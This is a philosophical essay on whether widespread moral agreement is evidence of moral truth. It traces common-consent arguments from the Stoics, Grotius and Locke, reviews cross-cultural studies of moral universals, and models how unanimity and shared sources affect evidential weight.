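# Common-Consent Arguments: Is Widespread Moral Agreement Evidence of Moral Truth?

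## What the common-consent argument says and where it comes from

A common-consent argument concludes that a belief is true, or probably true, because nearly everyone holds it. Philosophers also call it *consensus gentium*, Latin for "the agreement of the peoples", and for most of its history they used it to argue for the existence of God. The moral version might start from the claim that parents have a duty to care for their children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) lists this claim and the badness of pain as examples of moral views that more or less everyone accepts, at least among ethicists. The English philosopher John Locke, in *An essay concerning human understanding* (1690), thought that no moral rule had a better claim to be inborn than this parental duty, but he argued that even this rule was not inborn.

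Applied to parental duty, the argument is short.

1. Nearly everyone, in very different times and places, believes that parents have a duty to care for their children.
2. If nearly everyone believes a moral claim, that claim is probably true.
3. So parents probably do have this duty.

Another argument starts from the same kind of fact and reaches a more general conclusion.

1. People agree widely about many moral claims.
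2. The best explanation of that agreement is that there are moral truths and that people have some ability to recognise them.
3. So there are probably moral truths.

These two arguments can fail separately. The argument about parents assumes that there are moral truths and offers a way of finding one, so someone who doubts that there are any has no reason to accept its second premise. J. L. Mackie, the Australian philosopher who rejected every positive moral claim as mistaken, could grant that nearly everyone believes in parental duty and still deny the duty. The general argument, even if it works, does not show that any particular moral claim is true. People might recognise moral truths often enough to explain the overall pattern of agreement and still be wrong about parental duty. If parents do have the duty, then there is at least one moral truth, but this can't persuade someone who doubts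 all moral truths, because they already doubt that parents have the duty.

What "moral truth" means also matters. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. *Moral anti-realism* is the denial of this, and it takes several forms. Nihilists such as Mackie hold that there are no moral truths. Non-cognitivists hold that a moral conviction is not a belief and is closer to a desire or a dislike. Relativists and constructivists accept that there are moral truths but hold that they depend on people's standards, attitudes or practices. So even a successful argument for parental duty would not establish realism. A relativist can accept that parents have the duty and say they have it because everyone's standards happen to include it.

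Critics of both arguments usually attack the second premise, mainly with a *debunking explanation*, which explains why people hold a belief without appealing to its truth and so threatens its standing as evidence. Mackie suggested, for example, that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. Monogamy could still be right, but if his explanation is correct, people's approval is no longer much of a reason to think so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise notes that Mackie's account as a whole is neutral on whether moral facts exist, but that arguments from moral convergence to realism would fail if a broader theory built on his account explained the convergence better than realism does.

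### What "people agree" can mean

Defenders of the argument have used at least three different starting points. The simplest is *agreement*, where most people or societies hold the same view at one time. The second is *convergence*, where views that used to differ become more alike. The realist Michael Smith cites slavery, which was once intensely debated and is now much less so, and Michael Huemer builds a historical argument for realism on changes of this kind. The third is an as yet unobserved agreement, the one people would reach if they had all the relevant information, reasoned well and had thought the matter through.

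These differ a good deal in strength. Present agreement is the easiest to check but also the easiest to explain away, since a shared tradition or instinct would produce it too. Convergence looks like better evidence, because people who started with different views seem to have changed them for a reason, although imitation and conquest also make societies more alike. Agreement among ideally placed people would be the best evidence, since it rules out ignorance and bias by definition. But philosophers have not settled which influences count as bias (emotion is a disputed case), so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards confident estimates of how much disagreement would survive ideal conditions as premature. Estimates of how much agreement would survive, or newly appear, have the same problem.

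The philosopher David Wiggins wrote, "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." A common-consent argument runs in the opposite direction, from convergence to truth, so it needs the further assumption that false moral claims would not command convergence just as easily. Critics of moral realism can use Wiggins's principle as it stands, by arguing that if moral truths were accessible, there would be less disagreement than there is.

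### From the Stoics to Grotius

The ancient sources for the argument are mostly about gods. The encyclopedia entry *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* lists Cicero and Seneca among the argument's supporters. Seneca, a Roman Stoic, wrote in a letter that no nation is so far outside law and civilization that it denies the gods, and he inferred their existence from a sentiment "engrafted in the human mind". He did not explain what this sentiment was or why anyone should trust it.

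The Stoics contributed less directly to the moral version. They held that right reason shows what is good and evil for human beings, as rational and sociable creatures. Olsthoorn (2019), in *Grotius and Pufendorf*, traces this idea into seventeenth-century ethics, along with Cicero's account of how people begin with self-love and come to rank reason above that instinct. If all human beings share one nature and one reason, we would expect them to agree broadly about right and wrong.

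Richard Hooker, a sixteenth-century English theologian, applied the argument from consent directly to morals. In his work on the laws of the church, he appealed to the common agreement of humankind to support the view that certain moral principles are obviously binding. Agreement is then a sign of how people know these principles, because if anyone who considers a principle can see at once that it binds, nearly everyone should accept it.

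The Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius was much more careful about the inference in *Concerning the Certainty of Right in General*, the preliminary discourse to *The Rights of War and Peace* (1625). He first sought to prove the law of nature, meaning the moral rules that hold for all human beings as such, by tracing it back to notions that nobody can sincerely deny. He then added testimony from philosophers, historians, poets and, in last place, orators. He did not trust these writers individually, because they often bend what they say to suit their sect, subject or cause. But he argued that when many people of different times and places affirm the same thing, their agreement "ought to be ascribed to a general Cause".

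This seems right, though limited. Prejudice can explain one poet's opinion, but not why a Greek tragedian and a Roman historian with different prejudices reached the same opinion.

Grotius allowed only two general causes of such agreement. One is a correct inference from the principles of nature, and agreement that arises this way reveals the law of nature. On Olsthoorn's reading, these principles are facts about human beings as rational and sociable, and they make some acts obligatory or wrong in themselves, before any command from God. The other cause is universal consent, and agreement that arises this way reveals only the law of nations, a body of rules that exist because all or most states chose them for their common advantage.

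So agreement alone does not show which cause produced it, as Grotius recognized. He warned that writers use the names "law of nature" and "law of nations" interchangeably, so one has to tell the two apart by looking at the subject matter, not the testimonies. He held that a rule that people observe everywhere, but that does not follow from principles that are certain, must come from "a free and arbitrary Will". One therefore needs a separate derivation of a rule before taking the testimonies as evidence of a moral truth, and they then serve only as a check on that derivation.

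Grotius's list of causes also leaves out any instinct or interest that would lead everyone to the same verdict whether or not it was true. Witnesses' prejudices tend to cancel out when they differ, but not when all the witnesses share them. Such an interest appears in Grotius's own reply to the ancient sceptic Carneades, who derived justice from interest. Grotius argued that the law of nature comes from human nature itself, but he conceded that "Profit is annexed" to it. If people benefit from keeping the law of nature, they might endorse it everywhere for that reason.

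### Locke against general consent

Locke pressed this possibility much harder. In the early 1660s he wrote eight essays on the law of nature, which were first published in 1954. McGovern's *John Locke on Knowledge of the Natural Law* (1958) summarises them one by one. In the fifth essay, Locke argues that general consent cannot prove the law of nature.

Some consent comes from a contract, such as the agreement among nations to give envoys safe passage. Locke argued that the law of nature forbids harming anyone and gives no extra reason to spare an envoy, so the special rule is evidence only of the contract. It would belong to the law of nations. Other consent comes from natural instinct. Locke thought common practice an especially bad guide here, since the Egyptians and Spartans approved of stealing, and there would be no integrity left if the way people live determined what is right. He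 also held that even general agreement in opinion would not be enough to show that the thing agreed on belonged to the law of nature. A possible reason appears in his second essay, where he denies that people can come to know the law through tradition, partly because traditions differ and partly because relying on tradition is a matter of trust, which he did not count as knowledge.

Locke still accepted the moral law, though he rejected common consent as evidence for it. He believed that the order of the world shows that God exists, that God made human beings for a purpose, and that reason can work out their duties from this.

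The *Essay* has a slightly different target, the theory that moral principles are inborn, which universal consent was supposed to prove. Locke denied that this consent existed. He wrote that even the rule that parents should preserve their children is not universally accepted, since the Greeks and Romans exposed infants "without pity or remorse". He also listed more lurid customs from travel books, but these reports are less reliable. He expected the reply that people can break a rule they know. He granted this where the offenders feel shame or fear punishment, but argued that when a whole society openly permits a practice, it is not credible that every member is certain the practice is wrong.

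This is a strong objection to inborn principles, because a principle present in every mind from birth should be found in every society. It is a weaker objection to the common-consent argument, whose first premise requires only that nearly everyone agree. People in a society that exposes some newborns may also believe that parents owe care to the children they raise.

Another of Locke's remarks causes more trouble for the common-consent argument. He defended morality by insisting that the lack of universal assent did not bring the truth of moral rules into question. He wrote that they are "equally true, though not equally evident", and compared them to the theorem about the angles of a triangle, which people also have to work out. But if agreement would make a moral rule more probable, then a lack of agreement must make it less probable, at least a little. Someone who thinks the lack of agreement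 doesn't count against a moral rule should therefore not treat agreement as strong evidence for it.

Locke thought that where people do agree on moral rules, they agree because the rules are useful. In his view, God has joined virtue and public happiness, so each person benefits when others keep the moral rules and will recommend those rules to them "out of interest as well as conviction". Even robbers keep faith with one another, because a gang whose members cheat each other falls apart. Locke claimed that for almost every moral rule, some society rejects it, and he excepted only the rules that any society needs to hold together. His account resembles a debunking explanation, although he believed that the rules were true and that God had made them useful.

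Locke also noticed that people can share a rule while disagreeing about its basis. Asked why a man must keep his word, a Christian will answer that God requires it, a follower of Hobbes that the public requires it and the state will punish him otherwise, and an ancient philosopher that breaking it is dishonest and beneath human dignity. One could say that they reached the same conclusion independently, for different reasons, which would strengthen the case for the rule. Or perhaps the rule came first, because everyone needed it, and each school justified it afterwards. Locke's remarks about interest support the second reading, but his example does not settle the question.

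### The argument about God, and how far it carries over

Later philosophers analyzed the argument mainly as it applies to belief in God. *Common Consent Arguments for the Existence of God* sorts the serious versions into two groups. Defenders of the "biological" versions take the universality of the belief to show that it is instinctive, or that it answers an instinctive need, and then infer that it is true. The only reason John Stuart Mill could think of for an instinctive belief to be true was that God made the human mind and would not deceive it, which already assumes that God exists.

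The other group treats the belief as a product of reason. G. H. Joyce, a twentieth-century writer, argued that people dislike having a master, so nearly all of them would believe in God only if reason supported the belief very clearly. He added that if they were all wrong, human reason would be untrustworthy in general, which nobody can seriously accept. The entry gives two objections: most people seem to have acquired the belief from their upbringing and not by reasoning, and reason might fail on questions beyond experience while working well everywhere else. Some defenders made a weaker claim. The theologian Robert Flint called general consent "evidence that there are direct evidences" and denied that it was an independent proof. More recently, Thomas Kelly and Linda Zagzebski have analysed how much weight the agreement of many believers should carry.

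Much of this applies to morality with little change, since moral beliefs may also come from instinct or upbringing. But Mill's objection is somewhat weaker here, because a person who has other grounds for believing in a good God can argue without circularity that such a God would give people reliable moral instincts. (The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart argued this way for immortality.) Anyone without those grounds needs some other reason to trust the instincts.

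Joyce's argument, on the other hand, is weaker when applied to morality. Moral duties also restrict people, but reason is not the only thing that could lead people to accept them. A person who resents his own duty to keep promises still gains when everyone else keeps theirs, so he has a motive to endorse the rule whether or not it is true.

The biggest difference is in what agreement could be evidence of. Believers and atheists both assume that whether God exists does not depend on human opinion, but philosophers dispute whether moral truth does. If non-cognitivists are right, people who agree about parental duty share an attitude rather than a belief, so their agreement cannot be evidence that a belief is true. If constructivists are right, the agreement might be part of what makes the duty real.

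## How much moral agreement there is

The common-consent arguments about parental duty and about moral truths in general both start from a claim about what people believe. Grotius and Locke could check that claim only against ancient authors and travel books. Anthropologists and psychologists have since collected much better evidence, which supports a weaker version of the claim that nearly everyone agrees.

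### Seven kinds of behaviour in the ethnographic record

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for societies that disapprove of cooperation. They hold that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used this theory to predict that people everywhere would consider seven kinds of behaviour good: helping relatives, helping one's group, reciprocating, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's property.

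Their evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies (descriptions of societies based mostly on fieldwork). They used a stratified random sample of 60 societies from six regions. Each society had at least 1,200 pages of description and had been studied by a trained ethnographer who stayed for more than a year and knew the language. The researchers extracted 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms, and two authors read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs the first two had found relevant. The coders' initial judgments agreed moderately well overall but poorly on dividing resources, and they resolved all their differences through discussion.

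The coders recorded 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who according to one ethnographer admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. But seven other paragraphs described the Chuuk as approving of respect for property, so the researchers found no society that on the whole considered any of the seven behaviours bad.

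This is an impressive result, but 961 out of 962 is a proportion of the remarks that ethnographers happened to make, not of societies or people. The coders found approval of respect for property in 54 of the 60 societies and approval of helping relatives in 47, but approval of dividing disputed resources in only 9. They had no evidence either way about dividing resources in the other 51. Most of these gaps probably mean only that ethnographers didn't write about the subject, since the coders found more of the seven values in societies with more text in the archive (a correlation of 0.43).

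David Hume thought certain virtues were esteemed in all nations, and John Locke did not. Curry and colleagues conclude that "Hume was right, and Locke was wrong", but this is unfair to Locke, because their quotation from him leaves out his exception for the rules that hold a society together. Bravery and deference might fall outside that exception, but helping one's group, repaying debts and respecting other people's property are the sort of rules he had in mind.

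Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the survey to 256 societies, every society in the archive with paragraphs labelled as ethics. Coding so much text by hand was impractical, so they compiled lists of words and phrases for each of the seven values, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "kept her promise" for reciprocity, and had a program count them in 9,653 paragraphs. They used the earlier hand-coding to work out which word counts predicted that a value was present.

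| Value | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60 societies, predicted from word counts | All 256 societies, predicted from word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the word lists add generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect for superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fair division | 15% | 58% | 47% |
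| Respect for property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The predictions are not very accurate. The program matched the human coders about 80% of the time, but this is easier than it sounds because most paragraphs do not mention any given value. Human coders found family values in 138 of the 2,436 test paragraphs. The program correctly flagged 110 of these and wrongly flagged 469 others. A program that never flagged anything would have matched the human coders about 94% of the time.

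The bigger problem is that a word count doesn't distinguish approval from disapproval. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that "helping your family is morally good" and "helping your family is morally bad" would get the same score. They think this probably doesn't matter much, since the first study's hand-coders found approval in 99.9% of cases. But that means they rely on the first study for evidence of approval, which is what a common-consent argument needs. Their own study adds evidence that ethnographers in every region discuss these seven topics when they write about ethics, and about equally often.

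### Verdicts on particular cases

Ethnographies mostly describe general values, and people who share a value can still disagree about what to do. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports verdicts on three specific cases from 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine website. In all three, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone intervenes. In Switch, a man can divert it to another track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can also divert it, but it will then stop only because it hits the one worker. In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of it, which kills the man and saves the five.

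In all 42 countries, respondents accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% on average across countries), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). Acceptance was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States, and it was higher in countries where people can easily form new relationships. Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy, which is a greater disadvantage where friends are hard to replace. The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. But *Small-scale utilitarianism*, a study of a horticultural population in Nicaragua, also found high acceptance of sacrificing one person to save more, so this willingness is not limited to people who take online quizzes.

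In every country in the study, more people refused to push the man than refused to divert the trolley, but this shared ordering doesn't mean that most people judged the two cases differently. Respondents in the average country were split almost evenly on pushing, with 51% choosing to push, so at most 49% can have accepted the sacrifice in Switch and refused it in Footbridge. Some of those who gave the same answer twice may still have felt that pushing was worse, but a choice between two options doesn't record that.

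In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) tested whether people in different societies judge deliberate wrongs to be worse than accidental ones, a principle many people would expect to be universal. They interviewed 322 people in two Western societies and eight small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners. Each participant heard four stories, in which someone hit another person, took another person's bag, poisoned a village well or broke a food taboo. The researchers varied whether the person acted on purpose or by accident, or whether he had a motive for or against the act. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

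Overall, the odds of a judgement one step more severe on a five-point scale were about five times as high when an act was deliberate or motivated. The effect was largest for theft, where the odds were 20 times as high, and smallest for the food taboo, where they were 1.5 times as high. By society, it was largest in the two Western ones, Los Angeles and the village of Storozhnitsa. The researchers found no significant overall effect among the Himba or on Yasawa, a Pacific island.

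I would be a mistake to conclude that people on Yasawa see no difference between an accident and an attack.

With only about thirty participants per society, the study could easily miss a modest effect, and people may also be answering a different question from the one the researcher has in mind. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe an example from Madagascar. Malagasy people expect incest to bring catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and the whole community has to repair the damage. They seem to be ignoring intention, but Astuti and Bloch found that they understand its role perfectly well, even in cases of incest. They think about blame separately from what incest would do to society. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* adds that people everywhere judge by actions and outcomes alone in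 some contexts. Societies may therefore differ mainly in how many contexts they treat this way, which is a smaller difference but still a real one.

### Differences that might be basic

Philosophers who doubt moral realism are most interested in disagreements that would survive full information and good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these "radical" and describes two well-known attempts to find an example.

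In a 1954 study of the Hopi, a Native American people, Richard Brandt reported that they and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes, and he thought that differences in their non-moral beliefs could not explain this. That claim is hard to establish, because an outsider would have to know all the beliefs that bear on a practice, including religious ones that people may not volunteer.

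John Doris, Alexandra Plakias and Stephen Stich rely instead on research by the social psychologists Dov Cohen and Richard Nisbett. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North, and Cohen and Nisbett attribute this to a Southern "culture of honor" that permits harsh responses even to minor insults. Many early settlers in the South descended from herders, in Scotland for example, and a herder with a reputation for violent retaliation was less likely to lose his cattle to thieves. Doris and his colleagues argue that Northerners and Southerners would probably still disagree under ideal conditions, since neither side seems to be missing any non-moral facts.

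They present this as tentative, and critics have a reasonable reply. David Brink, a realist, counts a lack of systematic reflection as a shortcoming too, and Cohen and Nisbett did not test whether the difference would persist after such reflection. Someone who thought hard about why an insult should justify a beating might change his mind, though realists don't have much evidence for this prediction either.

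### What makes agreement look larger than it is

The honour research also exposes a problem with the survey of 60 societies. Curry and colleagues counted revenge for an injury as a form of reciprocity, so a society that demands violent revenge for an insult and one that only expects people to return favours would both count as approving of reciprocity. Doris and his colleagues could cite the same two societies as a case of deep disagreement.

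Broad categories often have this effect. Nearly everyone favours fairness, but the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, commenting on the survey, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had worked more thought a proportional split was fairer, while the other preferred an equal one. Property is similar. Curry and colleagues noticed considerable variation in who could own what, and in some societies people owned other people. They say that if they had coded for narrower rules, they would have found each one less often.

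Some claims get universal assent because of what the words mean. If "murder" means wrongful killing, nobody who understands the word can deny that murder is wrong, and two societies could both affirm it without agreeing about any particular killing. "Theft", "cowardice" and "favouritism" also imply disapproval. Wording affects the ethnographic evidence too. The coders treated the mere mention of "property rights" or "family loyalty" as a sign of moral approval, but an ethnographer might use either phrase only to describe how people live.

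Many rules also protect only insiders. The codebook for the 60 societies defined respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found examples such as Bedouin who considered stealing an enemy's cattle "an exploit to be proud of" and villagers on Wogeo, an island off New Guinea, who treated their boys' thefts from another village's gardens as a good joke. Distance seems to matter even to people who are only judging a wrong. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people condemned a wrong less if it happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of it. Two societies that each forbid stealing from their own members share a rule in one sense, but they may disagree about whether a particular raid was wrong.

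An ethnography also tends to present a society as if it had one opinion. Alfano and colleagues point out that the archive cannot reveal moral differences within a society, such as those between men and women or rich and poor. If elders praise obedience and young people resent it, the coders will probably record a society that values obedience. Ethnographers can also contradict each other. One wrote that the Navajo insist on repaying every debt, and another that they have no conception of a moral obligation to reciprocate. The common-consent argument is about what nearly everyone believes, and a count of societies is only indirect evidence of that.

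Finally, societies are not independent data points, because they inherit rules from common ancestors and borrow them from neighbours. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. Curry and colleagues used a sample designed to reduce the problem, but they acknowledge that some of it remains. Adding the rest of the archive presumably brings in more societies that are related to each other, so 256 societies are not four times as informative as 60. Shared ancestry doesn't weaken the bare premise that moral agreement is widespread, since people who inherited a belief still hold it. But it matters when someone generalises to unstudied societies or counts each society as independent evidence.

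### What makes agreement look smaller than it is

Other errors make moral disagreement look greater than it is. People who disagree about the death penalty may share a principle and differ only about whether executions deter crime. Some societies accept polygamy and others reject it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both verdicts could follow from the same basic principles applied to different conditions. Mackie knew of this possibility but played it down.

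Ethnographers also leave things out, since they did not set out to record the seven values and may not have bothered to write down what seemed obvious. Strict coding hides agreement too. The figure for fairness is low partly because the coders counted only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute, which excluded ample praise for sharing in general. Researchers who have asked people directly have sometimes found more agreement. Curry and colleagues list an earlier study in which people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated antisocial offences and broadly agreed on how much to tolerate each one and how to rank them.

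A survey can also find agreement only on the subjects it covers. *Using AI to identify moral categories in ancient taboo lists* questions whether current theories of morality represent the full range of moral concerns in non-Western societies. In another comment on the 60-society survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom asked whether there is any culture where people don't care what happens to a loved one's corpse. If there isn't, the survey missed a universal concern. But it also left out most sexual and religious rules, where one would expect plenty of disagreement, so it's unclear whether a wider survey would raise or lower the overall estimate of agreement.

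### The ban on killing, from principle to cases

Killing is a good test of moral agreement, because if people agree about anything, one would expect them to agree about this. "Murder is wrong" doesn't help, for the reason already given. The claim that at least some killings are wrong does have some content, and Awad and colleagues state that every culture prohibits some form of homicide. This is real agreement, since a society without any such prohibition is at least conceivable. But it doesn't identify any particular killing as wrong.

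A more useful rule would be that it is wrong to kill a member of one's own community without provocation or some other excuse. This is probably about as far as near-universal agreement goes, and the evidence for it is mostly indirect. The ethnographic surveys covered seven behaviours, but refraining from violence was not one of them. Bloom thinks that anyone who punched a stranger in the face, anywhere in the world, would have a lot to answer for, but he calls this an intuition. The best evidence may be that participants in the study by Barrett and colleagues, overall, judged poisoning a village well most harshly of the four offences.

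Societies begin to disagree over who counts as a member of the community. Standard examples are infanticide and the killing of old people, which some societies have accepted and others condemn. The rule against killing often doesn't cover enemies either. The codebook for the 60 societies lists going to war to defend one's group as an example of helping it, and so as something people should consider good.

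There is even less agreement about what counts as an excuse. In older counts that Curry and colleagues cite, 48 of 80 societies prescribe revenge. In a separate survey of 168 societies, 90 considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate, and 38 considered it a moral imperative. One ethnographer of the Pashtun wrote that a "revenge murder is the appropriate action in defence of honour" after a serious insult. (The word "murder" is his, and if it implies that the killing was wrong, it misrepresents what the Pashtun believed.) Opinion can also be divided within a single community. Montenegrins not involved in a feud badly wanted it to end, but deeply respected a clan that kept seeking revenge. Cultures also differ about what counts as self-defence and which crimes deserve execution.

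However, some agreement remains even as the cases become more specific. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments*, a comparison of Russian and Western participants, found that both groups judged harm to be worse when it was used as a means rather than caused as a side effect, when it resulted from action rather than inaction, and when it involved physical contact. The trolley results fit this pattern. People in different countries seem to react to many of the same features of a killing but weigh them differently, so they reach different verdicts on whether it is permissible.

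### What the premise can fairly claim

The evidence on parental duty is good but not very specific. The family category in the 60-society survey includes being a loving mother and a protective father, but also avenging a dead relative and taking the family's side in a dispute. The coders found approval of something in this category in 47 societies and disapproval in none. In an older survey of ten foraging societies, all favoured helping kin. Nearly every society probably expects parents to care for the children they raise. The evidence does not support a universal belief in a duty to every child who is born, or in a duty that always outweighs loyalty to the group. Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies differ in whether they put family or group first.

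The general argument needs only wide agreement about many moral claims. A fair version of its premise is that in nearly every well-described society, people approve of helping relatives and their own group, repaying what they owe and respecting property, at least among insiders and when no stronger obligation conflicts. There is less evidence for bravery and deference, and very little for fair division. This is still more agreement than the philosopher Jesse Prinz allowed in 2007, when he wrote that if there are substantive universal moral rules, "they have yet to be identified". He could reply that rules with so many exceptions are hardly substantive. That seems too strong, since a society that admired people for neglecting their children or cheating their friends would be a counterexample, and the coders did not find one.

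## When many people's agreement is better evidence than one person's judgement

Suppose nearly everyone believes that parents have a duty to care for the children they raise. Whether this is better evidence for the duty than one thoughtful person's opinion depends mostly on how likely people would be to believe in the duty if it didn't exist, and on whether their mistakes would have the same cause. Simple probability theory makes both points more precise. It also implies, oddly, that complete agreement can be weaker evidence than agreement with an exception.

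### Ten judges who agree

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Updating on the evidence means multiplying the prior odds of the claim by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Imagine some judges who answer yes or no to a moral question, each of whom is right with probability *p*, whichever answer is correct. If *p* is 0.6 and one judge says yes, the ratio is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so someone who started at even odds should now be 60% confident that the answer is yes. If *n* independent judges all say yes, the ratio is

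$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^n$$

When ten mediocre judges agree, the likelihood ratio is about 58, which takes someone from even odds to 98% confidence. Their agreement is therefore better evidence than the verdict of a single judge who is right 98% of the time, which has a ratio of 49.

*Independence* here means that once we know whether the claim is true, learning one person's verdict doesn't help us predict another's. Independent judges can still agree often, because they are all more likely to say yes when yes is correct, but their errors must be unrelated.

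The ratio depends heavily on the assumption that the judges are independent. If each of the 47 societies where Curry and colleagues' coders found approval of helping relatives were an independent judge with *p* = 0.6, the ratio would be about 190 million. Nobody should be that confident based on the survey, because societies inherit and borrow their rules.

### When all the verdicts have one source

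Now suppose there is a chance *c* that all the judges took their verdict from a *common source*, such as a teacher, a tradition or an instinct, which is right with probability *r*. Otherwise they are independent, as before. The ratio becomes

$$\frac{c\,r + (1-c)\,p^n}{c\,(1-r) + (1-c)\,(1-p)^n}$$

The top line is the probability that everyone says yes if yes is correct, which can happen because the source is right or because *n* independent judges are all right. The bottom line is the probability that everyone says yes if yes is wrong. With *c* = 0.1, *r* = 0.6 and ten judges, the ratio falls from 58 to about 1.6. Ten unanimous judges now raise someone's confidence from 50% to 62%, while one judge alone would raise it to 60%.

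A 10% chance of a common source has such a large effect because unanimity suggests that there is one. Independent judges who are right 60% of the time usually split, perhaps six to four. Even when the correct answer is yes, all ten will say yes less than 1% of the time. Judges who share a source always agree. So if all ten agree, they probably share a source, even though this was unlikely before they answered.

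The table gives the figures for different numbers of judges, all of whom say yes, starting from even odds on the claim.

| Judges | Ratio if they are certainly independent | Ratio with a 10% chance of a common source | Probability of a common source after the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 10% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 10 | 58 | 1.6 | 95% |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.5 | over 99.9% |

After the fourth judge, each additional yes makes the evidence weaker. The ratio tends towards *r*/(1 − *r*), the ratio one would get by consulting the source alone. A smaller chance of a common source delays this decline but doesn't prevent it. If the chance is one in a thousand, the ratio for ten unanimous judges is still only 13.

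Dissent can therefore make the majority's verdict more credible. If nine judges say yes and one says no, they can't all have taken their verdict from the same source, and the ratio is about 26. In this model, a nine-to-one vote is much better evidence than a ten-to-nil vote. But real traditions and instincts can influence most people and miss a few, so an occasional dissenter does not show that everyone else is independent. Still, someone who cites the near-universal belief in parental duty should explain why so few people have made a mistake about it.

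Agreement that comes from a common source can still be good evidence. If the source is right 99% of the time, universal agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 99. If it is right half the time, agreement is worthless as evidence, and if it is right less often than that, agreement counts against the claim. An evolved disposition could be a common source of this kind. For the most widespread moral beliefs, then, the strength of the evidence depends almost entirely on how reliable their source is and very little on how many people hold them.

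### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known result about group judgement is the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. If the members of a group vote independently on a yes-or-no question, and each is more likely than not to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the group grows. Matheson's *The Common Consent Argument* applies the theorem to belief in God, which billions of people share. If each person has a 51% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 250 is right 62% of the time, and the majority in a group of 10,000 is right 98% of the time.

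The theorem also implies that when each person is more likely to be wrong than right, the majority of a large group is even more likely to be wrong. If each person has a 49% chance of being right, a majority of 10,000 is right about 2% of the time. Matheson points out that it is hard to estimate people's reliability about God without first deciding whether God exists. One can instead look at their record on related questions, and religions disagree so much about the details that many believers must be wrong about those. The same test gives a mixed result for morality. Many societies prescribe revenge and many do not, so if there is a single truth about revenge, many societies are wrong about it.

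Condorcet's voters also don't resemble people who nearly all agree. A large group of independent voters who are each right 51% of the time will split about 51 to 49. If 90% of a large population of independent, equally reliable people accept a claim, either people are right about such claims 90% of the time and this one is true, or they are right 10% of the time and it is false. The vote fits both possibilities equally well, so one needs some other reason to think that people do better than chance before concluding that the claim is true.

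Braddock (2023), in *Resuscitating the Common Consent Argument for Theism*, offers a reason to trust widespread beliefs. He lists several that are true, such as that humans have hands, that the earth has one moon and that killing children is generally wrong, and he finds it difficult to make a long list of false ones. But we would expect this difficulty even if many widespread beliefs were false, because we compile such lists using our own beliefs. If everyone shares a false belief, it goes on the list of true ones. We can usually recognise a widespread error only after many people have given it up. The example about killing children also can't help to show that people are reliable about morality, because anyone who doubts their reliability will want a reason to count that belief as true.

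Some people may also lean towards yes whatever the truth is, which a single number for reliability can't capture. Someone who would believe in parental duty whether or not it existed is certain to be right if it does exist, but their belief has a ratio of 1, and so does the agreement of a million people like them. We therefore need to compare how often people would accept the claim if it were true with how often they would accept it if it were false. Debunking explanations are meant to show that these two rates are close.

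Both Condorcet's theorem and the likelihood ratios also assume that there is a truth for people to find. Someone who agrees with Mackie that no positive moral claim is true, and is certain of it, gives parental duty a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by 58 still gives zero. For a relativist, judges from two societies can give opposite answers and both be right, so they aren't voting on the same question. These calculations can therefore support the argument for parental duty only for people who already think there might be such a duty.

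### Copying and deference

Philosophers have examined the independence assumption most closely in connection with belief in God. Kelly (2011), in *Consensus Gentium*, imagines ten people doing the same difficult calculation. If the other nine all get 138, the tenth should usually give up his own answer, even if he is the best mathematician in the group, because he is more likely to have made one mistake than they are to have made nine separate mistakes with the same result. But if he learns that only one of the nine did the calculation and the rest copied, he should trust 138 only as much as he trusts that one person.

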